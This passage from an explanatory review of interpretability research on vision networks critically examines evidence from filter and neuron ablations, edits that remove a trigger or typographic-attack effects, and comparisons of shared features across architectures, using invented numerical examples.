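Yeo and colleagues applied the same method to generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. Intact CLIP recognises male lawyers, for example, much more reliably than female ones. The measure here is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the ten occupations where it is largest:

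| Change | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| gender heads removed | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| both changes | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| both changes, applied to random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

The full method reduced the gap most, but in all three models, changing random heads reduced it more than removing the located gender heads did. This comparison is again unequal because the random heads also received the strengthening step. Over all the occupations tested, removing the located heads left a smaller gap than changing random heads did.

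The accuracy gap between groups can also shrink because the model got worse. If accuracy is 90% for men and 30% for women, the gap is 60 points. Damage that cuts these figures to 40% and 20% reduces the gap to 20 points, although both groups are worse off. Reporting both accuracies would show whether an edit repaired the model or narrowed the gap only by damaging it. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it rises only if the model improves on the group it handles worst.

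### Whether an edit shows where a behaviour is stored

A successful edit does not show that the edited parts stored the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests this by comparing two methods for language models. Causal tracing is used to find the layers that hold a fact, by restoring parts of a disrupted network and checking whether the right answer returns. ROME changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If edits worked only where a fact was stored, ROME should succeed in the layers that tracing identifies and fail elsewhere. In the model GPT-J, however, ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer but the last, so a successful edit gives almost no information about where the fact was stored.

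Shah and colleagues acknowledge this result but count their own edits as evidence that locating a behaviour can help change it. They also point to work in which some methods correctly located information that researchers had put into a language model. The objection applies less strongly to COAR-Edit than to ROME, because COAR-Edit can only remove filters, while ROME writes new weights that can override what the rest of the network computes.

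Removal can still correct an error without touching its cause. Suppose an invented network gives a photograph of a pen a score of 5 for "pen" and 6 for "keyboard". Filter X mistakes the pen's clip for a key and adds 2 to "keyboard". Filter Y responds to wooden tables and subtracts 1.5 from "pen":

| Filter removed | Pen | Keyboard | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 6 | keyboard |
| X | 5 | 4 | pen |
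| Y | 6.5 | 6 | pen |

Both edits succeed, but only X caused the mistake about the clip. Testing both edits on photographs of pens on other surfaces would distinguish them, because removing X should still help and removing Y should make no difference. The Waterbirds and trigger edits worked on many new images, so they are better evidence about causes than the correction of a single photograph.

The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants a better classifier. But a successful edit helps show where a behaviour comes from only to the extent that similar edits elsewhere fail. One could test this in the trigger experiment by excluding the 25 filters COAR-Edit selected and having it select another 25 from the same layers. If editing the second set restored accuracy equally well, there would be no reason to think that the first set in particular holds the trigger.

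Removing the 25 filters mostly stops the trigger from working, and transplanting their activations would test whether they are also enough to produce its effect. For a picture without the blue square, one would replace the outputs of these filters with their outputs on the same picture with the square, and leave all other filters alone. If the filters are enough, the network should now tend to answer "aeroplane".

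## Whether the same parts matter for other images, datasets and architectures

Removing 25 filters stopped the blue-square trigger from working on pictures that had not been used to choose the filters, but those pictures came from the same dataset and were tested on the same network. Such a result might also hold for other photographs of the same class, photographs of a different kind, a network with the same architecture but different training, or another architecture. Each of these is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

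### Other images of the same class

Neuron Path selects one feed-forward neuron per layer, separately for each photograph. Wang and colleagues counted how often it selected the same neurons across the 50 validation photographs of each ImageNet class. In most layers of ViT-B-16, it selected a few neurons far more often than the rest for a given class.

A neuron that keeps turning up for bees might also turn up for everything else. To compare classes, Wang and colleagues calculated each neuron's share of the selections in its layer, then took the cosine similarity between the shares for two classes. The similarity is 1 if two classes use the same neurons equally often and 0 if they have none in common. Here is an invented example with one layer of four neurons:

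| Class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| fly | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| minivan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The similarity is 0.81 between bee and fly and 0 between bee and minivan.

For each of three randomly chosen classes, the classes with the most similar neuron counts tended to be related to it in meaning, while those with the least similar counts did not. The recurring neurons therefore seem at least partly specific to kinds of objects, since neurons that recurred in every class would make all classes about equally similar. But the evidence is examples judged by eye. Related classes also share surroundings, so two kinds of water bird could have similar paths because both appear on water. And the joint score can select a neuron that has a large activation but no influence, so a neuron can recur without the network depending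 on it.

A pruning experiment gives more direct evidence about new photographs:

1. For each of 40 photographs of a class, find the $t$ highest-scoring neurons in every layer.
2. In each layer, keep the $t$ neurons that came up most often for the class.
3. Set some or all of the other feed-forward neurons to zero and measure accuracy on the remaining ten photographs of the class.

Keeping five neurons in each of 12 layers and setting all the others to zero gave an accuracy of 54.1%. That is 60 of the 36,864 neurons in a model the size of ViT-B-16, although all the attention heads stayed active.

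The number is less impressive than it looks because each class had its own set of neurons. A photograph of a bee went through a network that kept the bee neurons, so the experimenters needed to know the right answer to choose the network. As in NeurFlow's tests on bees, a network that always answered "bee" would have scored well on the bee photographs. The experiment does show that neurons chosen using 40 photographs help keep the correct class ahead on ten others.

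Most of the 54.1% accuracy also doesn't depend on choosing neurons by their joint score. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the most active neurons instead, accuracy was 53.2%. Lengthening the path from six layers to 12 raised accuracy only from 52.1% to 54.1%. The attention heads might account for much of the result, so it would help to know the accuracy with 60 random neurons or with no feed-forward neurons.

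In another comparison, Neuron Path reached 67.7% and ViT-Slim, an existing pruning method, reached 10.0%. But ViT-Slim had to produce a single network for all 1,000 classes, while Neuron Path could use a different one for each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViT-Slim also had little training data.

### Why five neurons per layer did better than fifty

Wang and colleagues tried keeping 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 neurons per layer. Accuracy was highest with five and declined as they kept more. They conclude that only a few neurons matter and that most of the others are redundant or may even do harm.

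The second part of this conclusion doesn't follow. Keeping all 3,072 neurons in each layer leaves the network intact, and intact ViT-B/16 models are much more accurate than 54% (the one that Shah and colleagues tested reaches 80.7%). Accuracy must therefore rise again at some point as the number of neurons kept per layer increases from 50 to 3,072. The neurons added after the first five can reduce accuracy when most of the layer is set to zero, yet still be useful in the intact network.

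One possible reason is that a feed-forward layer adds up the outputs of its neurons, so large positive and negative terms may cancel. If one neuron adds 10 to a class score and another subtracts 9, keeping only the first changes the layer's total from 1 to 10. A set of 50 neurons could contain many large terms without the ones that normally cancel them, while a set of five contains fewer.

The extra neurons may also be a poorer choice. The top few in a layer may come up in most of the 40 photographs, but the fiftieth may come up in only two or three, and so may have been selected by chance. Using a separate set of neurons for each class may also contribute. If the top five neurons are specific to bees and the next 45 respond to many kinds of insect, adding those 45 raises the scores of the classes most easily confused with bees.

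Replacing the other neurons with their averages instead of zeros would test the cancellation explanation, because averages keep most of the usual balance. Choosing the neurons from 400 photographs per class instead of 40 would test the second explanation. Until someone runs tests like these, the result is weak evidence about how many neurons a class needs.

### Photographs of a different kind

A method can work on new data even if it identifies different parts there. Shah and colleagues tested COAR on six corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, and its scores predicted the effects of ablations with average correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. But they fitted new scores to the corrupted pictures, so a filter could have a score of 1 on a clean picture and −1 on a blurred copy, and both scores could be accurate. Comparing the two sets of scores would show whether the same filters matter.

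Shah and colleagues' edits test whether the same parts matter for other images, because they choose components using some images and test the effect of removing them on others. In one edit, they tried to make a ResNet-50 stop recognizing the class "chain-link fence". Their method, COAR-Edit, used ten photographs of fences and 50 other photographs to select the eight of the network's 22,720 filters whose scores were most reliably higher for fences. Setting these filters to zero cut accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same, with no comparable drop in any other class. They report similar results for folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers, with 15 filters removed for each.

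They then tested the network without the eight fence filters on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's classes, and on ImageNet*, which contains generated images of the classes under altered conditions, such as in water, at dusk or as a pencil sketch. Removing the filters again lowered accuracy on chain-link fences but not average accuracy. The filters must therefore respond to something that is also present in drawings, so they can't depend on colour alone.

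The edit could also carry over for a less interesting reason. In the last block of ResNet-50, each feature map affects a class score through a single weight. If the eight filters are in that block and have large weights into "chain-link fence", removing them would lower that score on any image that activates them, whatever its style. The filters would still matter for drawn fences, but the result wouldn't show whether earlier layers detect drawn and photographed fences in the same way.

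The other edit repairs errors instead of causing them, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation for its success. It concerns CLIP's weakness for written words. The dataset contains 180 photographs of household objects, with and without labels such as "taxi" or "iPad". CLIP's ViT-B/16 version identified 95% of the objects without labels. Shah and colleagues chose the components using only synthetic attacks, in which they pasted text on a white background into the middle of the photograph. They also used synthetic attacks to decide how many components to remove, and settled on 300 of the 82,944 rows of weights. These are the accuracies on photographs they had held out:

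| Attack | Before the edit | After the edit | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic text | 51% | 89% | 86% |
| real text in the scene | 54% | 86% | 78% |

Accuracy on photographs without text stayed about the same. The selection did not use real attacks, so the second row is good evidence that the same rows of weights carry the influence of both kinds of text. The paper's main text and appendix differ on the number of image pairs used for selection (15 or 25) and on which starting accuracy belongs to which attack, but neither difference affects this conclusion.

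Still, synthetic and real attacks differ much less than two arbitrary datasets do. Both use the same kind of objects and words such as "taxi" and "twitter", so rows that respond only to these words would pass the test. Choosing the rows with "taxi" and "twitter" and testing them with "EU" and "iPad" would show whether they respond to written text in general.

Components carried over less well in an experiment by Yeo and colleagues. They found CLIP's background heads using Waterbirds, but correcting those heads barely helped with photographs of other animals in unusual surroundings. Both datasets involve misleading backgrounds, but errors that people describe as the same kind can come from different parts of the network. For example, a head that links water with waterbirds may not affect how CLIP classifies a polar bear on grass.

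### The same architecture with different training

Whether "the same filter" matters in two networks trained separately from scratch has no direct answer, because a filter's number within its layer is arbitrary. If we swap filters 3 and 7 in one layer of a ResNet, along with their normalisation settings and the weights that later layers apply to their feature maps, the network computes exactly the same function. We therefore have no reason to expect a wheel detector to have the same number in both networks.

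Networks fine-tuned from a common starting point are an exception. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 separately for Waterbirds and CelebA. Filter 3 in both networks began as the same filter, so comparing its scores across the two would be meaningful. The researchers predicted the effects of ablations and made repairs in each network separately, but didn't publish a comparison of which filters matter in the two.

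Researchers can at least compare which layers contain the influential parts of separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues did this for ViT-B-16, which was trained on labelled photographs throughout, and MAE-B-16, which has the same architecture but was first trained to fill in missing patches. They scored neurons one at a time and took the top five for each image. The two models' distributions across layers were almost opposite, with many of these neurons in one model where the other had few.

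The finding applies to individual scores but not to neuron paths, which would look equally spread out in both models because a path has one neuron in every layer by definition. The path experiments suggest another difference between the models, since zeroing the paths did far more damage in MAE-B-16.

These results show that architecture alone doesn't determine where the influential neurons are. They are weaker evidence that the training method does, because there is only one model of each kind. Two supervised models that started from different random weights might also differ. Training five models of each kind and comparing the differences within and between kinds would separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting weights. Counting only the top five neurons may also exaggerate the contrast, since it would miss a layer with hundreds of moderately influential neurons.

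### Methods that work on other architectures

Even the layers of different architectures don't correspond to one another, but an experimenter can still apply the same scoring method to each network or look for parts with the same function.

COAR is easy to apply elsewhere because it only requires components that one can switch off and an output to measure. Shah and colleagues tried it on several kinds of model. The correlations here are averages over test examples, with about the same share of components switched off as when they fitted the scores:

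| Model | Data | Components | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 0.74 |
| vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 31,728 | 0.65 |
| network with one fully connected layer | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | chest radiographs | 22,720 | 0.70 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | objects with and without written labels | 82,944 | about 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | short stories | 64,512 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, a language model | yes-or-no questions about a text | 55,552 | 0.66 |

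The correlations show that the approach isn't limited to convolutional filters. We can't use them to determine which architecture is easiest to explain, because the models differ in the number of components, the share of them switched off and the task.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 pixel-scoring methods on eight networks. It measured how faithful the heat maps were, whether the highlighted pixels fell on the object, how stable the maps were when the image changed slightly, how concentrated they were and how long they took to compute. The ranking of methods depended strongly on the architecture, and rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

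The justification for Grad-CAM, one of the 13, doesn't fully carry over from ResNets to ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, uses the result as the map's weight and adds up the weighted maps. This makes sense for the last block of a ResNet, because the network itself averages each map and multiplies the average by a weight. ViT-B/16 computes its class scores from the final class token, so the patch outputs of its last layer have no effect on the scores and their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM therefore has to use maps from an earlier point, where the same reasoning no longer holds exactly.

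In the benchmark, Grad-CAM and a close relative located objects best in convolutional networks and most vision transformers when scored against rectangles drawn around the objects. They did badly on networks with linear attention, a form of attention that takes less computation. When Nishankar and colleagues scored the methods against pixel-by-pixel outlines, they found that much of the lead had come from the rectangle test being too easy. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, gave stable maps but located objects poorly. Seven of the eight networks are transformer variants, so the results for convolutional networks appear to rest on one network. Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran on only one of the seven transformers, because the others lack the attention structure these methods require.

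Nishankar and colleagues did not test scores for filters, neurons or heads, so their ranking shouldn't guide the choice of a component method. Hatefi and colleagues found that rules designed for faithful pixel maps on ViT-B/16 worked less well for pruning its neurons than rules tuned for pruning. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues is still a reason to repeat the ablation tests whenever a component method is applied to a new architecture.

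### Parts with matching functions

The other approach is to find parts of two networks that respond to the same thing. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes an early search across eight models, including supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50s, vision transformers and three image generators. The method works as follows:

1. Create 1,600 images with one of the generators and run them through the other networks.
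2. Resize the feature maps so that they can be compared position by position, then calculate the correlation between each unit in the generator and each unit in another network, over all images and positions.
3. Keep a pair of units only if each is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Keep the generator units that have such a match in every network, and merge those that respond alike.

About 50 concepts typically remained for a class or dataset. Some were objects or parts, such as a dog's nose, and others were contours, colours or shading. So at least some units respond in similar places across networks with different architectures and training.

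Mutual matching can make units in different networks seem more alike than they are. The most correlated pair of units in any two networks is always a mutual match, however low the correlation, so even unrelated networks would have some matches. The strength of the correlation matters as well as the number of matches. Two units can also respond together for different reasons. In one example, units matched as "tongue" in two networks responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible. The researchers warn that such correlations can be spurious.

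In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared a much broader set of 162 networks. They compared which images each network treats as similar, because individual neurons have no natural counterparts in other networks. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through each network and measured how similar each pair was in the second-to-last layer. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension is a list of numbers, one per photograph, and might be high for all food or all red objects.

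To find out whether dimension $k$ of network $m$ recurs elsewhere, they paired it with a dimension of each of the other networks and averaged the squared cosine similarities:

$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} \cos^2\big(\mathbf{w}_{m,k},\, \mathbf{w}_{m',\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of networks, $\mathbf{w}_{m,k}$ is the list of numbers and $\pi(k)$ is the paired dimension. For example, the lists (3, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0) have a squared cosine of 0.8. After a correction for matches expected by chance, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The highest possible score was typically about 0.84, because repeating the analysis on the same network doesn't give exactly the same dimensions.

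Widely shared dimensions were also easier to understand. People looked at the photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions and found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions involved a kind of object or an idea, sometimes along with a similar appearance.

Among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet, architecture had no statistically significant effect on how widely a network's dimensions were shared, but within the study's margin of error it could account for up to 29% of the variation. Among 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, those that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions. Seven CLIP models trained on different collections of web images had similar sharing scores.

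This is good evidence that different networks group objects in partly similar ways. It doesn't show which parts of a network produce the groupings, because one dimension may be spread over hundreds of neurons, and two networks could group objects the same way using very different filters.

### Why a shared feature may not be equally influential

A feature's influence on a decision depends on both when it is active and how the rest of the network uses it. *Rosetta Neurons* finds concepts that five networks share for the class "tench", a fish that people often photograph in an angler's hands. These concepts include the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt, but this doesn't show whether any of the networks uses the hand to recognise a tench.

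Suppose three invented networks each have a hand unit with an activation of 3 on a photograph and a fish unit with an activation of 2. Network A adds the hand's activation to half the fish's, B doubles the fish's and ignores the hand, and C works like A but has a second hand unit and uses whichever of the two is more active:

| Network | "Tench" score | Score with no hand in the picture | Fall when one hand unit is off |
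|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The hand units match perfectly and the networks give the photograph the same score, but only A and C depend on the hand. Switching off one hand unit shows this dependence only in A. A zero in the last column can mean that the network ignores the feature, as in B, or has a spare copy of it, as in C.

The closest large-scale evidence comes from Mahner and colleagues, who removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's table of similarities between photographs. Within a typical network, this loss had a correlation of only 0.08 with how widely the dimension was shared across networks. Dimensions specific to one network therefore contributed about as much to its similarities as shared ones. However, the experiment didn't measure class scores, so it doesn't show how much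 any dimension affects a decision.

One could test decisions directly by finding matching hand units in several networks, replacing their activations with averages and comparing how far each network's margin for "tench" falls. One would also need to ablate all the units that respond to hands in each network together, to catch spare copies like the one in C. Painting the hands out of the photographs would also help, because it doesn't require matching units. If the margin falls in two networks when the hands are removed, both rely on the hands, and ablation can then identify the parts responsible in each.
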